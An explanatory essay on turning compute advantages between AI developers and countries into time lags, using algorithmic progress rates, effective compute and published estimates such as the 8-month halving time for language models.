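# Converting compute gaps between AI rivals into time gaps under algorithmic progress

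## Compute, algorithmic progress and why a hardware lead wears away

Developers of artificial intelligence, whether companies or countries, compete partly on computing power, or "compute". Analysts usually state the gap between two developers as a ratio, such as five or ten times as much compute. A gap in time is the number of months by which one developer trails the other in what its AI systems can do. Converting the ratio into months requires knowing how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The compute needed has fallen fast for as long as researchers have measured it, so a hardware lead delays a rival that can use the better methods but doesn't shut it out.

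### Training compute

Developers train an AI model with a program that runs through a very large number of examples and keeps adjusting the model's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, by a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the fragments of words that make up the training text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

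Where a developer publishes neither number, an outsider can estimate the training compute from the hardware. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* does this for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second, for about five and a half days. If they averaged a third of their peak speed, which is a guess, the total was about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The language model in the previous paragraph would take about twelve million times as much. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that runs of that size now use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and that the past decade's advances came largely from larger training runs.

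More compute allows a bigger model, more training examples, or both, and performance tends to rise with compute along a fairly regular curve. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the slope from 809 language models and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. With the developer and period of release held fixed, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79. This multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a model that scored 50% would score about 69%. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models of their day, but only about a third of the variation across all 809, because small models differ widely in how well their makers built them.

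These attributions are statistical, not experimental. A count of training operations also omits some sources of improvement, such as the considerable gains developers have recently made by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. But for the most capable models, the link between compute and capability is strong enough to make a tenfold hardware gap worth worrying about.

### A line that moves left

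A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defines algorithmic progress using a graph with training compute along the bottom, marked off in factors of ten, and capability up the side. Models built with the same methods fall roughly on a rising line. When somebody finds a better method, such as a new way of filtering the training text, each capability takes less compute to reach and the whole line moves to the left. The term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading because it also includes improvements in data, which may account for much of the shift.

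Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name the two ways of reading the shift. Reading across the graph, at a fixed level of performance, shows an *access effect*, in which the cost of reaching that level falls and developers who could not afford it last year now can. The *performance effect* appears when reading upwards at a fixed budget, because every developer gets a better model for the same money, including the one with the largest budget.

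For any particular capability, algorithmic progress makes the leader's hardware advantage matter less each month, until the follower's smaller stock of chips is enough. Meanwhile, the leader uses the same progress to go further, so a follower who can finally build the leader's model of two years ago still hasn't caught up with the leader. Pilz and colleagues allow for an exception where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the compute has almost nothing left to gain there.

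Their argument also assumes that everyone has equal access to the improvements, which a leader may be able to prevent by keeping its own secret. It also measures progress in dollars. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but part of that fall came from cheaper computing. A comparison of two stocks of hardware should count operations instead, because it needs a measure that excludes chip prices.

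In the simple version, the line shifts without changing slope, so a new method saves the same proportion of compute on a small model as on a huge one. Epoch AI's essay calls this oversimplified because some improvements save more at larger scale.

### Effective compute and the two ways of stating a rate

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that need a third as much compute as last year's. The same model would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with last year's methods. This is the run's *effective compute*, which is the training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If the developer quadruples its hardware over the next year and methods improve threefold again, its training compute rises to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because hardware growth and efficiency gains multiply, its effective compute rises to 4 × 3 × 3 × 10²⁵, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

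OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. (The adjustment runs the opposite way, of course: money loses value over time and compute gains it.)

If two rivals use the same methods, algorithmic progress multiplies both of their compute budgets by the same factor, so a tenfold gap in hardware remains a tenfold gap in effective compute. The follower still gets closer to a fixed target, because its own effective compute grows.

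There are two common ways to say how fast the line moves. The *yearly efficiency factor*, written *a*, is the number of times less compute a fixed capability needs after one year. If *a* is 3, the capability needs a third as much. The *halving time*, written *h*, is the number of months in which the requirement falls by half. A year contains 12/*h* halvings, and each halving is a factor of two, so

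*a* = 2^(12/*h*).

A halving time of 8 months gives one and a half halvings a year, which is an annual factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Conversely, the halving time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the annual factor *a*, so a factor of 3 a year gives a halving time of about 7.6 months. Some papers use the *doubling time* of effective compute, which is the same number, because halving the compute needed for a task doubles effective compute.

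| Halving time (months) | Yearly efficiency factor | Compute still needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 | 35% |
| 12 | 2 | 25% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 6% |
| 3.6 | 10 | 1% |

The 8-month row corresponds to a well-known estimate for language models, published by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024. Epoch AI's summary gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, and more recent guesses tend to be shorter. The choice of row matters a lot because, as the last column shows, two years of progress cuts the compute needed to a third of the original at the slowest rate and to a hundredth at the fastest.

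### Where the measure came from

The measure goes back to two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown (2020). In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they calculated how much compute newer designs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, where the model's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures. They took mostly open-source versions of later networks, counted how many passes through the pictures each one needed to match that score, and multiplied by the number of operations in a pass.

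GoogLeNet, an early successor, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less. Most of that gain came from making fewer passes through the data, 4 instead of AlexNet's 90, and each pass also used about half as many operations. A 44-fold fall in seven years means the compute needed halved roughly every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Moore's law, the old trend in the price of computing, would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period.

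Hernandez and Brown then used this result to estimate effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and efficiency on their AlexNet test improved 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They rightly flagged this as the speculative part of the work, because it applies a saving measured on a small and by then easy task to the biggest systems of 2018. They suspected that 25 was too low. Machine translation had become 61 times more efficient in three years, and their method left out the advances that made AlexNet possible, because it measures gains only after someone has first reached a capability.

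That last limitation matters less when comparing rivals than in a history of AI, because a follower trying to match an existing model is in much the same position as the later networks in the experiment.

The choice of target is a bigger difficulty. If the target is easy, an old design needs only a little extra compute to reach it, so the newer methods look like a modest improvement. If it is hard, the old design might never reach it at any practical size, and the newer methods look like an enormous improvement. Epoch AI's overview of follow-up research on image classifiers says that the choice of target can change the estimated pace by around a factor of ten. The underlying paper, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), fitted a statistical model to many image classifiers instead of picking a single threshold. It estimated that effective compute doubled about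 every nine months, with a 95% interval from under 4 months to over 25. The 16-month figure from 2020 falls within that interval, but the interval is wide enough to include almost any rate one might have guessed beforehand.

### Chips on one side, months on the other

People want to convert compute gaps into time gaps because they can count chips but need to know how much time separates the rivals. Chips come from a small number of factories, and the buildings that house them in bulk are hard to hide. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy research institute, reported that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Such counts are very imprecise. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that China produces about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, the leading American designer,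 but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. Those figures correspond to ratios of 25 to 1 and 2.5 to 1. Still, outsiders can at least begin to count a rival's chips, which they can't do for its unpublished methods.

Officials describe the gap in months. At the same event, Sullivan put the American lead over China at about six months and credited it largely to chips, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government evaluator, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) based this estimate on test scores rather than chip counts. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. This interval, between the leader reaching a capability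 and the follower reaching the same one, is the *lag*.

Test scores are probably the better way to measure the current lag. But they can't be used to estimate how the lag would change if one side's chip supply doubled or an export ban failed, or what it would be for a capability neither side has reached. Those questions require starting from the hardware, as some analysts already do. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, compares a US compute advantage of about nine to one with a research lead of a few months, and argues that the compute advantage is the one that matters. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave America with roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. It argues that such measures, together with a crackdown on the copying of American models, might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with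 the Chinese developers it wants restricted, which is a reason to want to see how it converts the compute advantage into months.

In the simplest case, two developers use the same methods, get every improvement on the same day, and add no hardware. The leader has just trained its best model, and the follower, with a tenth of the leader's compute, wants to train one equally good. If the follower had half the leader's compute, it would have to wait one halving time. How long must it wait with a tenth?

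## The formula that turns a compute ratio into months

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has to wait for between three and four halvings of the compute requirement, because a tenth lies between an eighth and a sixteenth. The exact number is log₂(10), or about 3.3.

### A follower with fixed hardware

Suppose the leader's best model took *C* operations to train. The follower can afford *C/R* throughout, where *R* is the compute ratio, in this case 10. After *t* years of algorithmic progress, the same model takes only *C/a^t* operations. The follower can train it at the time *T* when this requirement has fallen to the follower's budget:

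*C/a^T* = *C/R*.

The leader's compute cancels, which leaves

*a^T* = *R*,

and taking logarithms of both sides gives the lag:

*T* = ln *R* / ln *a*.

The answer is in years, because *a* is a yearly factor. With *R* = 10 and *a* = 3, it is 2.303 divided by 1.099, or 2.1 years, which is about 25 months. The same formula in terms of the halving time is

*T* = *h* × log₂ *R*.

Here log₂ *R* is the number of halvings the follower must wait for. A factor of 10 is 3.32 halvings, and at *a* = 3 each takes 7.6 months, so the lag is again 25 months. Because *C* has dropped out, only the ratio matters. A tenfold compute gap would produce the same lag between two university groups as between two superpowers.

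Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use this arithmetic to think about how small a computing cluster the inspectors of a future treaty would have to watch. At threefold progress a year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. (Two years at that rate is a factor of nine, so their round number arrives about a month early.)

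Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, squaring the ratio only doubles the lag. At a ratio of 10, the follower waits 25 months for the compute requirement to fall tenfold. At a ratio of 100, it waits another 25 months for the requirement to fall tenfold again. Each doubling of the ratio adds one halving time, or 7.6 months, whether the leader goes from twice the follower's compute to four times or from 50 times to 100 times, although the second step takes far more extra compute.

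This also makes the lag fairly insensitive to errors in chip counts. Overstating *R* by a factor of two overstates the lag by only one halving time. Errors in *a* matter more, because ln *a* divides the whole expression. The table gives the lag in months for a follower whose hardware stays fixed. The values 2, 10 and 50 are the bottom, middle and top of a range guessed in Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress.

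| Compute ratio | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 40 | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| 30 | 59 | 37 | 18 | 10 |
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 24 | 14 |

In any row, the lag at *a* = 2 is between five and six times the lag at *a* = 50. A tenfold compute advantage could mean a lag of more than three years (*a* = 2) or about seven months (*a* = 50).

### A follower that keeps adding chips

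Fixed hardware might describe a rival under a complete blockade, but most rivals keep adding chips. Let the follower's training compute multiply by *g* each year. At time *T* it can afford *g^T* × *C/R*, and the model it wants still takes *C/a^T*. Setting these equal gives (*a* × *g*)^*T* = *R*, so

*T* = ln *R* / (ln *a* + ln *g*).

Bengio and colleagues report that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, which gives a *g* of about 5. With *R* = 10, *a* = 3 and *g* = 5, the lag is 2.303 / 2.708 years, or about 10 months. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth of frontier language models since 2020 runs from 4 to 6, which changes the lag only from 11.1 to 9.6 months. Including *g* also makes the choice of *a* less important. At *g* = 5, a tenfold ratio gives a lag of 12 months if *a* is 2 and 5 months if *a* is 50, compared with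 40 and 7 months in the table.

The fivefold figure describes the developers at the front, and a rival that has trouble getting chips may grow more slowly. In data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, against 4.8-fold for models from elsewhere. At 2.9-fold a year, the Chinese models would have needed about two years to reach the training compute then typical of the largest models elsewhere. That lag counts compute alone (*a* = 1). If methods also improved threefold a year, the Chinese models would have reached the same capability in just under a year.

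Growth also comes in steps. Developers can rent chips with almost no wait, according to Epoch AI, but an expansion big enough to need a new chip factory, at around $300 billion, has a lead time of four to five years. A follower at that stage might have a low *g* for several years and then a jump.

The two logarithms add because hardware and methods multiply in effective compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive the same sum more generally in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They treat capability as a smooth function of algorithms times compute, and show that its growth rate is proportional to the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithms. If capability depends only on effective compute, the shape of the function doesn't affect the lag, because the follower matches the leader's model when it matches that model's effective compute.

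Whitfill and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that *a* and *g* are independent. In their model, researchers find better methods by running experiments, and algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Suppose the world's chip growth slowed so that ln *g* fell by half, taking *g* from 5 to about 2.2. If *a* stayed at 3, a tenfold compute ratio would give a lag of 14.5 months. In their model, however, ln *a* would also fall by half, and the lag would double from about 10 months to 20. They leave human and AI research labour out of their main model, a choice they admit is contestable, so the real lag would probably be between 14.5 and 20 months.

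### Late methods and long training runs

Now suppose the leader's methods take *d* years to reach the follower. At time *T* the follower is using the methods of time *T* − *d*, with which the model takes *C/a^(T−d)* operations. Setting this equal to the follower's budget and solving as before gives

*T* = (ln *R* + *d* ln *a*) / (ln *a* + ln *g*).

If the follower gets new methods half a year late, its lag rises from 10 months to about 12.6. Half a year of algorithmic progress at *a* = 3 is equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 in compute, so the delay has the same effect as raising the compute ratio from 10 to 17. The follower's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so it makes up that factor in about two and a half months. If its hardware is fixed, its effective compute grows only through better methods, and the delay adds the full six months, for a total lag of 31 months. Even a follower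 with as much compute as the leader would trail by about two and a half months if its methods arrived half a year late.

Half a year is a plausible value for *d*, though the evidence is thin. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, several other developers had their own within months.

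The same essay points out that a developer able to copy a rival's methods on the day of release would still need time for a new training run, say three months. Counted from the leader's release, this lengthens the gap from 12.6 months to 15.6. Adding the three months is right only if the follower's access to the methods also starts at the release. If the gap is instead measured between the starts of the two runs, the training times cancel, because the leader's run took months too.

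A developer short of chips can also run them for longer. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips and trains for three months. If the follower trains for nine, its disadvantage in training compute is only 3.3 to 1. With fixed hardware and *a* = 3 it can start after 13 months instead of 25, and since its run takes six months longer than the leader's, it finishes 19 months behind. But if its stock of chips is also growing fivefold a year, the long run is a mistake. The follower would finish about 11 months behind, a month later than if it had waited for more chips and trained for three months. (This supposes that it can't add chips in the middle of a run.)

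For similar reasons, Epoch AI estimates that no one should train for longer than about nine months. Each extra month of training adds a smaller percentage to the run's total compute, while each month of waiting before the start brings better methods and cheaper chips at a steady rate. The two gains are equal when the run lasts 1/(ln *a* + ln *p*) years, where *a* is the yearly improvement in algorithms and *p* is the yearly improvement in computing per dollar. With Epoch AI's values of *a* = 3 and *p* = 1.35, that is 8.6 months.

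The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and, on that trend, will reach the limit around 2027. Longer runs account for part of the fivefold annual growth in training compute. If runs stopped getting longer and chips weren't added faster to compensate, *g* would drop to about 3.6. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and prompt access to methods would then lag by nearly 12 months instead of 10.

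### Looking back and looking forward

"How far behind is the follower?" can mean two things. The *backward lag* is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. The *forward lag* is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If both developers' hardware grows at the same rate, the two are equal. Otherwise the backward lag depends on how fast the leader has been growing, and the forward lag on how fast the follower will grow:

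backward lag = ln *R* / (ln *a* + ln *g* of the leader),

forward lag = ln *R* / (ln *a* + ln *g* of the follower).

Take a leader whose compute grows fivefold a year and a follower whose compute grows threefold, which is close to Epoch AI's figures for China and everyone else. With *a* = 3 and *R* = 10, the backward lag is 10 months and the forward lag is 12.6. (It is a coincidence that a half-year delay in methods gave the same number.)

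The ratio also grows by a factor of 5/3 each year, from 10 to about 17 after one year, 28 after two and 46 after three. The backward lag therefore rises by about 2.3 months a year and the forward lag by about 2.8, reaching 17 and 21 months after three years. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors' lead to widen in this way, because those investors have historically increased their spending faster than anyone else.

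The follower will reach the leader's present level in 12.6 months. Its backward lag on that day will also be 12.6 months, because the leader is at that level today. Today's forward lag is therefore a forecast of a future backward lag. If the follower grows more slowly than the leader, today's backward lag, the figure usually given, understates how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level.

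A follower also reaches the leader's present level much sooner than it catches up with the leader. If the growth rates are swapped, so that the follower's compute grows fivefold a year and the leader's threefold, the follower reaches the leader's present level in 10 months, but the compute ratio takes four and a half years to fall from 10 to 1. Shared algorithmic progress does not change the four and a half years.

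Both lags can also be estimated from test scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) does this for Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. On a combined index of many tests, Kimi-K3 fell between two OpenAI models that had come out 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier, which gives the backward lag. For the forward lag, scaling01 extended Moonshot's trend and predicted that in late December the company would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which came out in April. That would be a lag of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 7 to 10.6. The forward lag is a forecast and depends on guesses about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up research. But Mythos Preview affects only the forward lag, because Kimi-K3 was far below its level.

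The leader's later plans don't enter the forward lag at all, provided new methods keep coming. They might not if the leader is the main source of them and stops work. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability *s* each month, and copying closes a fixed share *δ* of whatever capability gap *G* remains. While the leader is moving and the follower keeps pace, the ordinary lag is *G*/(*s* + *δG*) months. If the leader halts, there is less left to copy every month, and catching up takes

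ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months, where *u* = *δG/s*.

Here *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research, measured when the leader halts. The catch-up time divided by the ordinary lag is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, which is always more than 1. When copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, *u* is 3.9 and the catch-up time is twice the lag, so a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

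Gan's 80% is the share that reconciles a forecasting group's judgments of six and twelve months, not a measurement. The model may be more useful for showing what happens when both sides agree to pause while their stocks of chips keep growing. In its fuller version, a follower that breaks the agreement at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. A follower that waits a year first needs 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7.

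### What has to hold for the formula to work

All these versions except Gan's assume that all compute is equally usable for training, that capability has a single scale, that developers share their methods, and that *a* is constant.

Compute ratios usually come from counts of chips or spending, but the formula uses the ratio of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, making training data and other research. If both rivals divide their compute in the same way, the ratio is unaffected. But if the follower learns from the leader what works and can put a fifth of its compute into final runs instead of a tenth, a ratio of 10 becomes 5, and the lag at *a* = 3 and *g* = 5 falls from 10 months to 7.

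Applying the formula to countries raises a further problem, because no single developer has all of a country's chips. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects China to be only three to six months behind an America with five times its compute, because what matters is the compute in a single project. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. If a country has five times as many chips as its rival but splits them evenly among five companies, none of them has more training compute than a company that gets all of the rival's chips.

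The formula's assumption that capability is a single quantity that rises with effective compute is harder to defend, because the lag between two developers can differ from skill to skill. Kimi-K3 was comparable to the best American models at coding, but on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, it was still behind an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

Some evidence suggests that a single scale is a tolerable approximation within one kind of task. Whitfill and colleagues studied two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes built using the same methods. They compared each model's training compute with the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. On logarithmic scales, the points lay near straight lines. A single slope for both families, with a separate starting level for each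 family and test, accounted for about 91% of the variation. The lines are therefore roughly parallel, as the formula requires, but there are only 30 data points from two families, and the lines flatten somewhat at the top.

The formula's least plausible assumption is that developers have equal access to methods. Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress calls it clearly false that every developer has equally good algorithms and data at a given time. The delay *d* corrects for this only crudely, because it assumes that everything the leader knows reaches the follower after the same lag. Pilz and colleagues also note that their model allows each developer only the capabilities of models it has trained itself. A follower that downloads or steals the leader's finished model skips the wait, and a compute ratio can't predict when that will happen.

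Finally, the formula uses one value of *a* for the entire wait. For a hundredfold ratio at *a* = 3 and fixed hardware, progress would have to continue at the same rate for more than four years. If the rate varies, the follower waits until the product of the yearly factors reaches *R*. For example, if progress is threefold in the first year and twofold per year after that, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips waits 33 months instead of 25.

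## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Nobody has measured the yearly factor *a* directly for the most capable models. That would mean retraining last year's model with this year's methods and counting the operations saved, which no developer does in public. Researchers instead estimate it from existing models' training compute, release dates and test scores. Their central estimates range from about 3 to 20 or more.

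### Records and regressions

The more direct approach is to pick a score and record the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. If the record is 10²⁴ FLOP one January and 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP the next, *a* is 4. Since two models rarely get the same score, researchers take the models within a narrow band of scores, keep each one that used less compute than all earlier models in the band, and fit a line through those.

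This requires few assumptions but a lot of data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and a test that can separate today's models would have been too hard for those of a few years ago. A band may contain only a few record-breakers, and if two of them come out close together, the estimated rate of progress can be absurd. Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

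The alternative is to fit a single equation for performance, in terms of compute and date, to all the models at once. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and a model trained a year later with the same compute scores 5 points higher. A year of progress then has the same effect as half of a tenfold increase in compute on a logarithmic scale, so *a* is 10^(5/10), or about 3.2.

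This estimate divides one slope, the yearly gain at fixed compute, by another, the gain from more compute. If the yearly gain is still 5 points but ten times the compute adds only 5, *a* is 10. Misjudging how much compute helps therefore distorts the estimate of how fast methods improve, even if the yearly gain is exactly right. Much of the disagreement over published estimates is about this denominator.

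### The 2024 estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the usual baseline, the 8-month halving time mentioned earlier, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, including 25 they tested themselves, and had enough information to use 231. The models date from 2012 to 2023. Few tests were in use throughout that period, so they measured how well each model predicts the next token in three standard collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia. Researchers express this as a *loss*, which is lower when the predictions are better.

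Their starting point was a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022. It relates the loss *L* to the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. The other two terms shrink as the model gets bigger and trains on more text. Ho and colleagues multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so in the equation a 2022 model is equivalent to a bigger 2020 model trained on more text. Because training compute is about 6*ND*, the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

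The fitted numbers in the later, conference version show how this works. Ho and colleagues put the exponent β at 0.030 and the yearly improvement in the text term at 0.038. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.27, so a year of progress was worth as much as multiplying the training text by e^1.27, or about three and a half. The gain for parameters was close to zero. Together these give a halving time of between six and seven months. (The split between text and parameters is fragile. Ho later wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse it, while the total was more stable.)

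They tried about 90 versions of the equation. Some allowed different exponents for each collection of text, and some allowed the exponents to change over time. They chose between the versions by checking how well each one predicted models left out of the fit. The headline figure of 8 months (an *a* of 2.8) refers to the compute needed to reach a given loss.

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues also estimated how quickly the least compute needed to match a particular model had fallen. It had halved every 11.7 months for Megatron-LM, a model from 2019, and every 16.6 months for ALiBi, a more recent one. These rates correspond to yearly factors of 2.0 and 1.7, well below the main estimate. The researchers gave them little weight because the answer depends on which model one chooses to match, and few later models with known compute came close enough to count.

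"Progress" in this work means anything that lowered the loss for a given number of parameters and tokens during *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. That includes training on better text, or on text that happens to resemble the test. In one experiment on a small copy of GPT-3, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training mix cut the model's perplexity (the loss in another form) on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. That change would appear as greater efficiency in a fit of this kind. The estimate excludes everything developers do after pre-training, such as the further training that produces reasoning models.

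Applying this rate over many years is also somewhat doubtful. Halving at this pace from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, and Ho and colleagues note that their data doesn't show a gain of even 10,000-fold. They didn't expect it to, since hardly anyone was training enormous language models in 2014, but the 22,000-fold figure is still an extrapolation.

### One estimate, two intervals

The 95% confidence interval given earlier for this figure, 5 to 14 months, comes from the March 2024 preprint. The version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This is odd, because lowering the confidence level should make an interval narrower. Epoch AI's summary still has the older numbers, and people quote both intervals.

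The results inside the two versions explain most of the change. Each version contains one estimate from the equation that Ho and colleagues preferred and another from pooling many equations:

| Version | Preferred equation | Many equations pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) |
| Conference | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |

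The preprint's headline interval comes from the preferred equation, while the conference version's is the pooled interval. Both central figures round to 8, so the change is easy to miss. The conference version also gives the pooled interval's confidence level inconsistently, as 95% in its main text and 90% in its abstract and an appendix.

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives a different explanation, which is that he and his co-authors recalculated the interval with updated data. Something did change between the versions, since the preferred equation's estimate fell from 8.4 months to 6.1. But neither kind of interval widened much. For the preferred equation, the top of the interval is 3.2 times the bottom in the preprint and 3.4 times in the conference version. For the pooled estimate, the ratios are about 12 and 13. Updated data can account for only a small part of the difference. (Ho also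 mentions a bug in the code, which made little difference to the numbers.)

The wider interval (2 to 22 months) is the better one to use, because the narrower one (5 to 14 months) assumes that the preferred equation has the right form, and several others predicted the left-out models about equally well. For a tenfold compute ratio and fixed hardware, the narrower interval gives a lag of 17 to 47 months, while the wider one gives 7 to 73 months. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end.

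### When better methods and bigger budgets go together

Like the simplest lag formula, all of these equations assume that every developer has the same methods at any one date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) examines what happens to the estimates when this is wrong. Whitfill argues that developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are, and that this distorts the denominator.

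Suppose a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. A small developer and a large one with ten times the compute each release a model in the same month. If the large developer's methods are also twice as efficient, it has 20 times the effective compute, and its model scores 13 points more. An analyst who assumes that both use the same methods will conclude that ten times the compute is worth 13 points rather than 10.

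A year later both developers train again with the same budgets, and methods that are now three times as efficient add 4.8 points to each score. The analyst divides 4.8 by 13 instead of by 10 and gets a yearly factor of 10^(4.8/13), or 2.3, when the true factor is 3. If the large developer's methods are instead half as efficient as the small one's, its advantage in effective compute is only fivefold, its model scores 7 points more, and the analyst estimates a yearly factor of about 4.8. The estimate is therefore too low when developers with larger budgets have better methods, and too high when they have worse ones.

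Companies that use more training data could plausibly have either better or worse methods than their rivals. A company with a huge collection of training text probably also has good engineers to clean it, but a company with much better methods may not need a huge budget. For example, Whitfill imagines Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best model. If Anthropic can win with a modest amount of data, it has no reason to pay for more.

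To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated losses for a world in which efficiency improved by 45% a year, using the real dates and amounts of training text from Ho and colleagues' data. The standard fit gave progress of 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the errors depends heavily on how much developers' methods differ, which Whitfill had to make up, and he warns against taking the results too seriously.

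He also found a hint that the estimated rate of progress is too fast. Experiments that hold the methods fixed and vary only the amount of text put the exponent β at around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated around 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the yearly gain divided by β, a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too fast. The true halving time would then be six years instead of 8 months, and *a* would be about 1.12. A tenfold compute advantage over a rival with fixed hardware would be worth 20 years.

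This correction is large, but it assumes that the two exponents are comparable, and they may not be. Ho and colleagues noticed the gap between them and suspected that it came from the size of the models in their data, about 80% of which took between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP to train. Over that range, Hoffmann's scaling law and an earlier one with a much smaller exponent predict similar slopes, so the two are hard to tell apart in these data. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation also drops the unavoidable loss *E*, which changes what the exponent describes, although they got similar exponents when they put *E* back. Whitfill agrees that the two results could differ for many reasons besides selection, and presents the factor of nine as a first pass.

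### Measuring the return to compute within a family

Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments. A cheaper one is to measure the return to compute across models of different sizes that one developer built with the same methods and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using a much broader measure of capability than next-token prediction.

They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests and placed models and tests on a single scale. Each model has a capability and each test a difficulty, and the difference between the two predicts the score. When capability equals difficulty, the model should get 50%. No model has taken every test, but enough have taken overlapping sets of tests to connect the old, easy tests to the new, hard ones. On this scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

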